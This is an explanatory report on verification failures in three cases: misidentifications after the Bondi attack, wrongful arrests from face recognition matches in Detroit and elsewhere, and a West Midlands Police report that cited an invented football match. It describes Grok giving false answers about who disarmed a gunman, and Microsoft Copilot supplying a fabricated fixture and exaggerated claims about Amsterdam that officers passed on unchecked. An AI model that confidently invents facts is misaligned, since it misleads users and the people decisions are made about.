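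None of this reveals who a person is, so a journalist also has to talk to someone. According to Nieman Reports, the "golden rule" at the BBC's desk for such material was to phone whoever had posted it, because genuine witnesses are usually keen to talk. Ahmed was in hospital, but the television network 7News spoke to his cousin, Mustafa, who named him. Nobody could have reached Crabtree. If a reporter had messaged the Naveed Akram on Facebook to ask who he was, rather than why he had done it, he would have denied involvement. One careful message would also have been easier on him than the night of calls that Sunil Tripathi's family endured.

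### Independent sources for the right name

AFP requires at least two independent sources for the central claim of a fact-check, but journalists may find it harder to judge whether sources are independent than to count them. In his article on the fake site, Schenk lists five news organisations that named Ahmed, among them the BBC, Time and Fox News. But the BBC passage he quotes credits 7News for what the family said. Others may have relied on the same interview, in which case all five reports could go back to one cousin, and the true name would have spread in much the same way as the false one.

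Newsrooms could rely on Ahmed's name once people with their own knowledge of him confirmed it, which took until Monday or later. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, named him at a press conference, the premier of New South Wales visited him in hospital, and his parents spoke to ABC. On Sunday night, an editor could reasonably have published the name with the words "according to his cousin", which would have shown readers how much evidence there was.

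Professional newsrooms are vulnerable to circular sourcing too. The Tow Center found that most of them relied on news agencies to verify footage and did no further checks. One foreign editor said that rechecking an agency's video would mean rechecking every story it sent. Relying on agencies saves a lot of work and is usually safe, because they have staff who know the place and the language. But if an agency makes a mistake, hundreds of outlets may repeat it, and their agreement will look like corroboration.

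### Whether to name a suspect

An editor who is sure of a suspect's name still has to decide whether to publish it. The Associated Press (2024) normally requires more than one source when sources are anonymous, but in rare cases accepts a single source who has authority and gives enough detail to put the information beyond question. It also tells staff to make a real effort to reach anyone a story portrays negatively. It is unclear whether ABC had a second source for Naveed Akram's name, but a second source would have confirmed the name without protecting the other man.

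News organisations differ on when to name uncharged suspects. *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories* describes the Associated Press' policy of leaving names out of short reports on minor crimes. The agency still allows names in reports on murder and similar crimes, partly because a name may help protect the public. RTDNA's *Covering Crime*, guidance for American broadcasters, recommends that each newsroom decide its policy on uncharged suspects in advance.

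British law is stricter. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 additional material* explains that a person under police investigation normally has a reasonable expectation of privacy about it. In 2018 a judge awarded the singer Cliff Richard £210,000 in initial damages because the BBC had reported a police search of his flat, even though the police had supplied the information. *WFZ v BBC*, a note by the law firm CMS on a 2023 case, concludes that the protection between arrest and charge extends further than lawyers had thought.

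Once police had accounted for both Bondi gunmen, one dead and the other in hospital, there was little public-safety reason to name the suspect. There was still a case for publishing his name, because other outlets were already reporting a police raid on the family's home, and people who lack a true name may adopt a false one like David Cohen. A newsroom that publishes the name can reduce the risk to namesakes by giving the suspect's age and suburb in the same sentence and stating that he is in hospital. It can also warn readers that profiles under that name may belong to other people.

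### AI tools as image checkers

Software helped journalists check some of the Bondi pictures. Matt Martino, who was leading the fact-checking team ABC News Verify, ran two suspicious images through Google's SynthID Detector. It found Google's invisible watermark in both the picture of Ostrovsky's make-up and one that supposedly showed a gunman in the Philippines. In *Journalists put to the test as Australia grappled with Bondi attack* (2026), an article by the Australian journalism institute PIJI, Martino said his team had been "lucky", because other companies' tools do not leave this mark.

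A detected watermark is good evidence that an image is artificial, but the lack of one is little evidence either way. AFP does not let its staff rely on a detection tool alone. DW ran the beach video through a detector and also compared it with photographs of the real cliff.

Existing tests of chatbots measure only part of what people needed from Grok that night. Full Fact's repeated questions cannot show how chatbots handle the first hours of an attack, and the photojournalists' pictures in the Tow Center's test were easier to trace than a bystander's hour-old video. Grok's answers are also a year old, and newer models may do better with the same footage. A fair test would give chatbots a new video while false accounts of it are spreading, and would score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer like Grok's about the palm tree.

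### Were the newsrooms too slow?

A rumour can reach a million people while an editor waits for a second source. The order of events in Sydney only partly supports the idea that careful newsrooms are bound to be too late. The times below come from AAP, Indicator, EBU Spotlight, Arab News and Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*.

| Sydney time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 6:40 p.m. | The attack begins |
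| About 6:45 p.m. | Ahmed disarms a gunman |
| About 7:45 p.m. | The video is circulating on X |
| About 8 p.m. | Searches for "Naveed Akram" begin to rise in Australia |
| About 9:30 p.m. | The wrong Naveed Akram learns that people are accusing him |
| By about 11 p.m. | 7News has named Ahmed, and experts have called The Daily a fake site |
| Early Monday | Grok gives its first false answer |

Journalists had Ahmed's name within about four hours. Grok's errors began later, when a correct report was already online, so in this case the chatbot was both slower and less accurate than the newsroom. Its answers gradually improved after users repeatedly corrected it, but it still occasionally credited Crabtree.

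Akram's case fits the objection better. The threats reached him about 90 minutes after searches for the name began to rise, and the fact-checks that cleared him appeared on Monday and Tuesday. Faster fact-checking might have shortened his ordeal but probably couldn't have prevented it. Strangers found him by searching for a name that was correct, so delaying its publication or including more detail with it might have protected him. It is unclear whether ABC published the name first. If social media users had it earlier, a delay by ABC would have achieved less.

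Volunteers on X also wrote Community Notes to correct misleading posts. Indicator found 358 notes about Ahmed and Crabtree written between 14 and 16 December, and more than 11% of all notes written on the day of the attack concerned Ahmed. X displays a note only if people who have disagreed on other subjects rate it as helpful, which guards against partisan notes but means that many never appear. The volunteers could draw on journalists' work, because 7News had already named Ahmed and experts had exposed the site. Grok's answers eventually reflected similar reporting. When Information Age asked it who had tackled the gunman, its answer gave Ahmed's name and traced the name Crabtree to a site registered on the day of the attack.

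## Face recognition in Detroit: what happens to a rule that a match is only a lead

A police officer who trusts a suggested name too soon can put an innocent person in jail. Many American police forces therefore have a written rule that a face recognition match is only a lead, much as federal guidance treats tips. Detroit police arrested at least three people after false matches between 2019 and 2023, and in 2024 the city agreed to far more detailed rules.

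The software in these cases returned real photographs of people who resembled someone on camera. The error came when officers treated the resemblance as an identification.

### How a police search turns a photograph into a name

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, often from a security camera. Software locates the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It then compares this template with those of the photographs in a database, such as mugshots or driving licences, and scores each one for similarity.

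The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two templates, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*. If templates had only two numbers and the probe's were (3, 4), a stored face with (4, 3) would score 0.96 and one with (5, 0) would score 0.60. Real templates are much longer, but the calculation is the same.

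The software returns a list of candidate matches, and an analyst compares the faces and picks one or none. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for a Florida man, notes that such a list can contain hundreds of faces. The culprit may be far down the list, and if he isn't in the database, everyone on it is innocent. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so it probably contains a close lookalike for most people.

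Some systems show the score as a percentage, but its size depends on the scale the developers chose. The software in Mueller and colleagues' experiments counted two faces as a match if they scored above 0.3. The researchers stretched the scale so that this threshold appeared as 0.5, which turned a score of 0.86 into 0.9 for the same pair of faces. A 93% face match does not mean a 93% chance that the police have the right person, and the same is true of the 94% gait match in the pipe bomb case.

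### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

A camera recorded a man stealing watches from a high-end shop in Detroit. Michigan's face recognition software returned hundreds of photographs, from which a trained state examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked one of Robert Williams, who was innocent. The picture came from his driving licence, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), Coulson later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. After Coulson picked the photograph, Detroit police held a photo line-up, arrested Williams in January 2020 and detained him for about 30 hours.

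Coulson's examination was a human check on the software, but it could only test whether the two faces looked alike. The state police told the Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate their leads. In this case, the investigators used a line-up that included the man Coulson had chosen. The judge reviewing the arrest warrant application might have noticed this weakness, but Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the judge by omitting facts, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

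Detroit police had no policy specific to face recognition before the arrest. Afterwards they wrote one that required three independent sign-offs, according to a police statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). That policy was presumably in force in February 2023, when officers arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match and another photo line-up. Extra sign-offs can catch a careless comparison, but three people looking at the same two photographs can't tell a culprit from an innocent person who looks like him. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the department changed its rules on searches and line-ups again after Woodruff's arrest.

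### Why a line-up adds so little to a match

In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. The test is fair only if an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. In a fair line-up of six pictures, a witness who guesses will choose the suspect about one time in six.

A face search breaks that condition because the software picks the suspect, perhaps from millions of people, for looking like the culprit. Police often choose fillers who look like the suspect, so they tend to look less like the culprit than the suspect does. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post.

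Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up. If detectives found their suspect through a phone record, witnesses might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by 7. If a face search produced the suspect, witnesses might pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.4. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 10 before the line-up, being picked raises the probability of guilt from 9% to 41% in the first case and to 12% in the second.

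In its complaint, the ACLU argues that the witness's choice adds no evidence beyond the match. This is slightly too strong, since a witness may remember a scar that the camera missed. A witness who rejects the suspect also gives the police a good reason to look elsewhere, if they accept the answer.

Two men in St. Louis beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, so badly that a brain injury left him with almost no memory of the attack. A detective used face recognition to search about 250,000 mugshots with a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, and chose Christopher Gatlin from the results. Eight months after the attack, officers showed Feldman six photographs. He put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to another man. An officer asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and Feldman changed his answer to Gatlin.

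That answer was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge watched the recording of the line-up and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The lead detective said in court that these steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

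### The rules Detroit accepted in 2024

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 on 28 June 2024 without admitting liability. The agreement, part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), sets rules for each stage of an investigation.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Request | Officers may search only with a still image, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. |
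| Image | The analyst must describe the picture's quality and reject an unsuitable one. |
| Candidate | A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the choice and sign it. |
| Lead report | The report must warn that the result is not a positive identification. It must show the original picture and any enhanced version, list anything that makes the result less reliable, and give the number and dates of other photographs of the candidate in the database. |
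| Before a line-up | A supervisor must confirm that independent, reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. A face match alone does not count. |
| During a photo line-up | Only someone who saw the culprit in person may take part. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the pictures one at a time, with at least five fillers. The line-up may not include a picture from the face search. |
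| Arrest | Officers need further independent evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and two commanding officers must approve in writing. |
| Court | Police must attach the lead report to any warrant request for a person it names and give it to prosecutors if charges follow. |
| Oversight | Detectives must take training, and the department must report weekly and yearly to a civilian board. Breaking the rules is major misconduct, for which the remedy is dismissal. |

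The first rule would have prevented the search that led to Williams, because its list of crimes does not include shoplifting. The rules on line-ups and arrests matter more for serious cases, since they require evidence that does not depend on resemblance. The department's form lists DNA, fingerprints and phone records as examples of such evidence. The rule about other photographs is probably useful too. If a database holds five pictures of a man and the search returns only one, his likeness to the culprit may depend on the angle or lighting in that picture.

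Two of the rules leave room for error. The agreement sets no numerical standard for when a picture is unsuitable, so analysts must judge for themselves. It also requires the second examiner to corroborate the first one's choice, but does not require the second examiner to compare the faces without knowing that choice.

The agreement required the department to audit, within 180 days, every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and until then the department may not propose weaker rules.

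The ACLU's complaint of July 2026 counts 15 known wrongful arrests nationwide after false matches, and none of the cases it names is a Detroit arrest later than Woodruff's. This is an encouraging but indirect sign that the rule is working, and the evidence is weak because such cases can take years to emerge. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland, in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026.

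The ACLU still opposes police use of face recognition, but its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls Detroit's policies the best in the nation for police forces that insist on using it. According to the ACLU's complaint, Indiana also forbids arrests based only on a match and a photo line-up.

### Police forces that had the rule and made the arrest

The Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 of those departments did not show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, an uncorroborated result was called a "100% match".

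These figures count departments that had done this at least once, so they don't mean that two-thirds of arrests lacked evidence. The departments that shared detailed records may differ from those that did not. Fortune (2025) reports that in most cases, police also failed to gather basic information such as alibis. In New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

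Such errors are hard to find because the police often leave the search out of their paperwork. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) covered more than 1,000 cases and found that many defendants never learned of the search. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who omit the search are hiding the unreliable step from the judge.

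Police in Florida made an arrest despite having evidence against the match, according to the ACLU's complaint. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A face search on poor security footage listed Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. (The complaint calls him Robert, but CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) calls him Richard.) The culprit was reportedly a regular customer, but Dillon told police he had never been to the town. A search of number-plate records found no sign of his vehicles in the county around that date. The complaint alleges that the officer left all this out of the warrant application and held a photo line-up with a witness who had not seen the crime.

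Police arrested Dillon in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later, but he needed nearly a year to clear his record, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

Jacksonville Beach's written policy described face search results as "strictly investigative leads". The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office Dillon is also suing, had once said, in a remark quoted by Orlando Weekly, that he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that any liability lay with the officer. All three agencies seem to have agreed that a match is only a lead. Unlike Detroit's agreement, however, the Jacksonville Beach policy, as the complaint describes it, did not state what an officer had to check before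 seeking a warrant.

The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, shows how doubt about a lead can disappear when one police force passes it to another. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran pictures from fake IDs through their own software during a fraud investigation. Their chief said it identified a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). They sent the result to police in neighbouring Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud. A detective there compared security video with Lipps's social media and licence photographs. This tested the resemblance again, but not whether she had been in North Dakota. She says she has never been to Fargo.

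Fargo's detectives also wrongly assumed that their colleagues had sent security pictures through the state's own system, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports. She first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October, but the detective did not learn she was in the state until 5 December. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* dates her release to 24 December, the day after a judge agreed to dismiss the charges.

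Fargo's police chief first defended the department's safeguards, then admitted mistakes in March 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026). A prosecutor's office had reviewed the case before the arrest, so a second review did not prevent the arrest here either. Lipps sued in September for $10 million. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that police treated the match as probable cause without corroboration.

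A recent court decision may give officers more reason to fear personal liability if they ignore the rule. In Florence, Kentucky, the Post had found four arrests without independent corroboration, one of which ended in a guilty plea. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers must be free to use common sense. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a Florence detective who had allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud on a match alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officers from such lawsuits. Osorio must still prove his case.

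### How a suggestion changes what people see

Police policies rely on a person to reject the software's bad suggestions. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how well people resist them. They asked 376 volunteers to judge whether the faces in 12 difficult pairs belonged to the same person, and excluded 33 who failed an easy test with celebrities. Some volunteers saw the pairs without labels. Others were told, by a label on each pair, that a computer or a person had judged the faces to be the same or different. Each pair was labeled "same" for some of these volunteers and "different" for others.

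When two faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 19% of the time without a label, 25% when a label said "same" and 17% when it said "different". Labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's. A colleague's choice could therefore sway Detroit's second examiner as easily as the software's could.

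Fysh and Bindemann (2018) had reported a similar effect in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, where wrong labels reduced accuracy in all three experiments.

A confidence score has a less consistent effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a culprit's face with three candidates, none of whom was the culprit, and randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as more similar to the culprit than the one with the lowest (4.2 versus 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). But the scores did not affect whom they accused. The 110 people who picked someone split about evenly among the three scores.

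Background information had a stronger effect on accusations. In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the matching criminal record. In a 2015 Jacksonville case described in the ACLU's complaint, an analyst similarly sent officers a man's criminal history along with his photograph. The two tasks used faces of different races, so the experiment can't show that background information is always more persuasive than a number.

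The participants were not police examiners, and most did badly on a test of attention. Professionals may be more cautious, but Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which professional face examiners erred about 30% of the time on simulated searches. They also describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches, and real examiners more often declared a match with whichever print appeared first. Many police users also have little training. A government report found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training.

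But people don't always defer to software. In two experiments, Mueller and colleagues gave 110 people the answers of a system that judged all 160 pairs of faces correctly. The participants knew that its accuracy on similar tests was above 99.9%, yet none matched its perfect score. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people in earlier experiments often overturned a system's correct decisions and missed its errors.

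A passport officer would often do better to trust such a system, which compares a traveller with one photograph. A detective needs to be more cautious because a police search can return a convincing lookalike even when the culprit isn't in the database. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and criminal records from the analyst and shuffling the candidates. They also suggest adding lookalikes who could not be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. If the analyst picked one of them, the error would be clear before anyone was arrested.

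### What accuracy tests show about a blurred picture

Police have good reasons to want face recognition. It can suggest a name when a victim remembers nothing, and officers credit it with solving difficult cases. After the Capitol attack, federal investigators combined it with phone location data and social media posts in prosecutions that produced more than 1,200 convictions. Relying on witnesses without the software is risky too. The Post cites 986 American exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness identification, more than a quarter of the total.

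Face recognition software is very accurate in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, and seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in the Post's investigation were Black. More recent tests found very small differences between groups for the most accurate programs, according to Biometric Update. This is a good reason for police to choose those programs, but the differences may be larger when the photograph is poor.

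High accuracy in such tests shows that a program rarely confuses two people when it has a good picture of each. A hood, a mask or a bad angle hides some of the detail the program uses to tell people apart. Das and colleagues' software, for example, misidentified more than a third of the people in unenhanced footage from a real security camera. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested the technology's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

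The size of the database also matters. If a program wrongly matched two different people only once in a million comparisons, a search of FACES would still return about 38 false matches. A perfect ranking would place the culprit above them if his photograph were in the database.

Even a correct match may lead police to an innocent person. In July 2024, Miami police used face recognition to identify Jason Vernau in a picture from a bank where someone had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. Vernau was the man in the picture, but he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque that day, and the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. He spent three days in jail. His lawyer said that the police never checked the time of the transaction or Vernau's bank accounts, either of which would have revealed the mistake.

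## West Midlands Police and the football match that never took place

In October 2025, police in Birmingham, England, wrote a report on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, whom the city had just barred from a match at Aston Villa. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United, but the two clubs have never played each other. The false reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that British police forces can get with their office software.

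The case involved public-order intelligence, which police use to predict trouble at an event, and nobody was a suspect. But Parliament and the police inspectorate examined it closely enough to show how one invented sentence passed through a police force.

### How the match entered the report

A safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and other bodies discuss an event's risks, considered the Aston Villa match. The police first planned to host the away supporters. On 1 October a chief inspector held an online meeting with Dutch commanders who had policed disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. West Midlands Police then came to prefer a match without away supporters, and on 16 October the group agreed. The match was played without away supporters on 6 November.

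The prime minister called the decision wrong, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it. For that meeting, the police supplied a report in which the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics, wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023.

Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, corrected this at a parliamentary hearing on 1 December, transcribed in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On the date Copilot gave, West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos, and he thought Maccabi had been playing a Ukrainian team. If so, both clubs had a match that day, which could have made the error harder to notice.

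The chief constable, Craig Guildford, described the search at a second hearing, recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An officer had looked in the national football intelligence system, found nothing about earlier Maccabi visits, and then searched the internet. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed that the system held nothing on Maccabi in Britain. Maccabi had played at Chelsea and Stoke some years before, and Roberts said that officers file a report if anything notable happens at a match. The empty result therefore suggested that those visits had passed without serious trouble. Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, asked why the officer had not stopped there.

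The officer apparently wanted a date for the report, and Copilot supplied one instead of declining to answer. It is unclear what the officer typed or whether Copilot cited a web page.

### Why the force denied using AI

At the first hearing, Guildford blamed the error on "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee, "We do not use AI", and said the reference to the match came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. His letter, quoted in Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job*, acknowledged that the result "arose as result of a use of Microsoft Co Pilot".

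The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that Guildford did not mislead MPs on purpose. Whoever used Copilot was not authorised to, and staff did not at first tell Guildford or Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who testified with him. But other people in the force knew about it by 6 January, and MPs had asked Guildford about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The word "search" may have added to the confusion, because someone who asks Copilot a question can honestly say they searched for the answer, and a colleague may assume they used Google.

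The home secretary said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days. He said the "political and media frenzy" around him had begun to harm the force (Jacques, 2026, *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*). On 19 January the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog for England and Wales, began an independent investigation (IOPC, 2026).

In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure that anyone checked the report properly. Two other senior officers face investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC has made no findings against any of them.

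### Who could have caught it

The person who asked Copilot could have checked the claim by looking up West Ham's results for November 2023. The force's intelligence staff should then have seen it. In a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary found that some of the report's contents had bypassed these staff (Cooke, 2026). The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report.

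O'Hara told MPs that police staff normally assess an intelligence report, look for corroboration and give it a code that governs how others may use it. Mick Wilkinson, the chief inspector who had spoken to the Dutch, distinguished intelligence from "information", which can be anything that might inform a decision. The West Ham match was never intelligence by his definition, although it appeared in what officers and MPs called an intelligence report.

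Lord Mann pointed out that a force worried about Maccabi supporters would naturally ask the Metropolitan Police how those supporters had behaved at West Ham. One phone call would have exposed the error. When Kohler asked why nobody had made it, Guildford replied that the item was irrelevant. This is a weak defence, because if the match had been real, it would have been the most recent evidence of how these supporters behaved in Britain.

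Reviewers outside the force had less chance to catch the error. The UK Football Policing Unit completed its review of the force's decision on 21 October, before the force submitted the report. The safety group saw the report, but its members had little reason to doubt that the match had taken place. They could more easily have questioned the claims about Amsterdam, because official Dutch accounts were already public.

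### Errors that did not come from one invented match

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the West Ham match to AI. These are some of the others:

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | Dutch commanders said 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a match in Paris. |
| 500 to 600 Maccabi supporters targeted Muslim communities. | Supporters targeted some individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and most Muslim neighbourhoods are elsewhere. |
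| They threw members of the public into the river. | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal. The attackers were apparently from a pro-Palestinian group. |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | Official reports mention one assault on a driver, as well as damage to other taxis. |
| Several police officers were injured. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

Copilot probably played a larger part than Cooke's list suggests. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of these claims were in a letter the police sent to the safety group on 10 October, six days before the ban. The letter included the claim about people in the river, but the committee does not specify which of the letter's statements came from Copilot.

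Other failings were unrelated to software. Wilkinson turned his handwritten notes of the Dutch meeting into an email and threw the notes away, so inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said. The force did not ask police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. It also had intelligence in early September that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors, yet its written case focused on the visitors' behaviour.

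Cooke attributes the exaggerations to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. He wrote in his letter that he had found no sign of antisemitism, political interference or malign intent in the conduct of individual officers. According to Westminster Brief, the home secretary told the Commons that the force had looked only for evidence to support the ban it wanted. The committee found no conspiracy but concluded that evidence was "selected partially in order to justify the ban". It could not rule out that political pressure had played a part.

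O'Hara denied that anyone had searched for the West Ham match to defend the ban. He told MPs that officers had heard about it at an early planning meeting, when the force still expected to host the supporters. If that is right, the officer who asked Copilot may only have been gathering background information. But O'Hara also said in that answer that nobody had used AI, so his account of the timing needs support from a dated record.

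### How much the invented match mattered

The invented match probably made almost no difference to the ban. The safety group had already agreed to the ban on 16 October, and Cooke found that the police did not mention the match in their briefing that day. Commanders may have had the match in mind when they recommended the ban, and it was also in the report for 24 October, when the group could have changed its decision. But the sentence about the match did not allege any violence, and a recent visit to London without reported trouble would have been, if anything, a reason to let the supporters come.

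The AI material about Amsterdam mattered more, because it described violence and reached the group before the decision. On 8 October, two days before it sent the letter, the force had asked the group to review whether away supporters should attend. Roberts called the conversation with the Dutch police the "tipping point". Copilot therefore probably didn't create the force's preference, but it may have helped to persuade the group, because the letter was the reply to the chair's request on 9 October for a clearer rationale.

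The invented match did more damage after the ban. Anyone could show that it never took place, which gave critics a good reason to doubt the rest of the report. The mistake was in a background paragraph, but Guildford's denials raised questions about his honesty.

### What carries over to criminal investigations

A detective who asks a chatbot about a suspect's past could get an invented arrest in reply, like the one Grok produced for Wess Roley, as easily as this officer got an invented football match. Senior officers in Birmingham approved the report without finding the error, so requiring a superior's signature offers little protection if the superior sees only the finished text.

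The consequences would be different in a criminal investigation. Maccabi's supporters could not attend a match, and the ban damaged trust between the police and Birmingham's Jewish community, but nobody went to jail because of the West Ham claim. The safety group also had to act on a forecast, whereas a criminal court needs evidence about something that has already happened. A defence lawyer can challenge that evidence, but Christopher Gatlin and Angela Lipps still spent months in jail before their cases collapsed.

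A false claim about a suspect may also last longer than one about a football match. Football results are public and thousands of people remember them, but few people outside the police can check whether officers questioned someone five years ago.

### A record beside each claim

The force could have kept a short note beside each factual claim, recording the tool, the prompt, the source and who checked it. For the West Ham match, the note might have read, "Copilot; asked when Maccabi last played in the UK; no source opened; unchecked." The silver commander would then have known to look up the fixture or delete the sentence. Guildford could have given MPs a correct answer at the first hearing, and inspectors would not have had to rely on an interview to learn where the claim came from.

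The notes would also have helped with the human errors. Guildford explained the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers as a commander's "professional assumption", while the Dutch commanders recalled giving that number for Paris. A note made at the time would have shown which account was correct. Readers would also have seen that the report of 24 October did not corroborate the letter of 10 October if both had listed the same Copilot answer as their source for a claim.

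A source note doesn't guarantee that the information is reliable. An entry reading "Dutch police, 1 October" would have looked sound even if Wilkinson had misunderstood the conversation, so the force also needed to keep his original notes. The record also wouldn't have stopped commanders from choosing only the facts that suited them. Staff who use a forbidden tool have a reason to leave it out of the record, so a force that wants honest entries may have to treat staff who disclose its use more leniently than those who hide it.

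Some police uses of AI are easier to check because the source already exists. Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a system that turns recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version also produced hallucinations. An officer can check such a statement against the recording if the force keeps the recording and gives the officer time to listen to it.

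### Rules for UK police since the case

Guildford's temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across West Midlands Police in January 2026 to prevent further hallucinations, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Other forces have regulated its use instead. Kent Police (2026) published a procedure for Copilot on 20 January, and Avon and Somerset Police has an acceptable use policy dated the same month. Kent held a consultation before publishing its procedure, so work on it probably began before Guildford's letter.

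In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, listed national guidance that includes a handbook on AI, a set of principles that all chief constables have signed, professional guidance and a checklist. But she added that chief constables decide which systems to deploy.

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, has since introduced a ten-minute online course on Copilot. The college's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* summarises the course as "Use. Check. Own." Officers must consider the source, sense and impact of an answer before relying on it, and they remain accountable for what they use. They may not use Copilot to create or edit material that forms part of the evidential process unless their force has specifically approved it.

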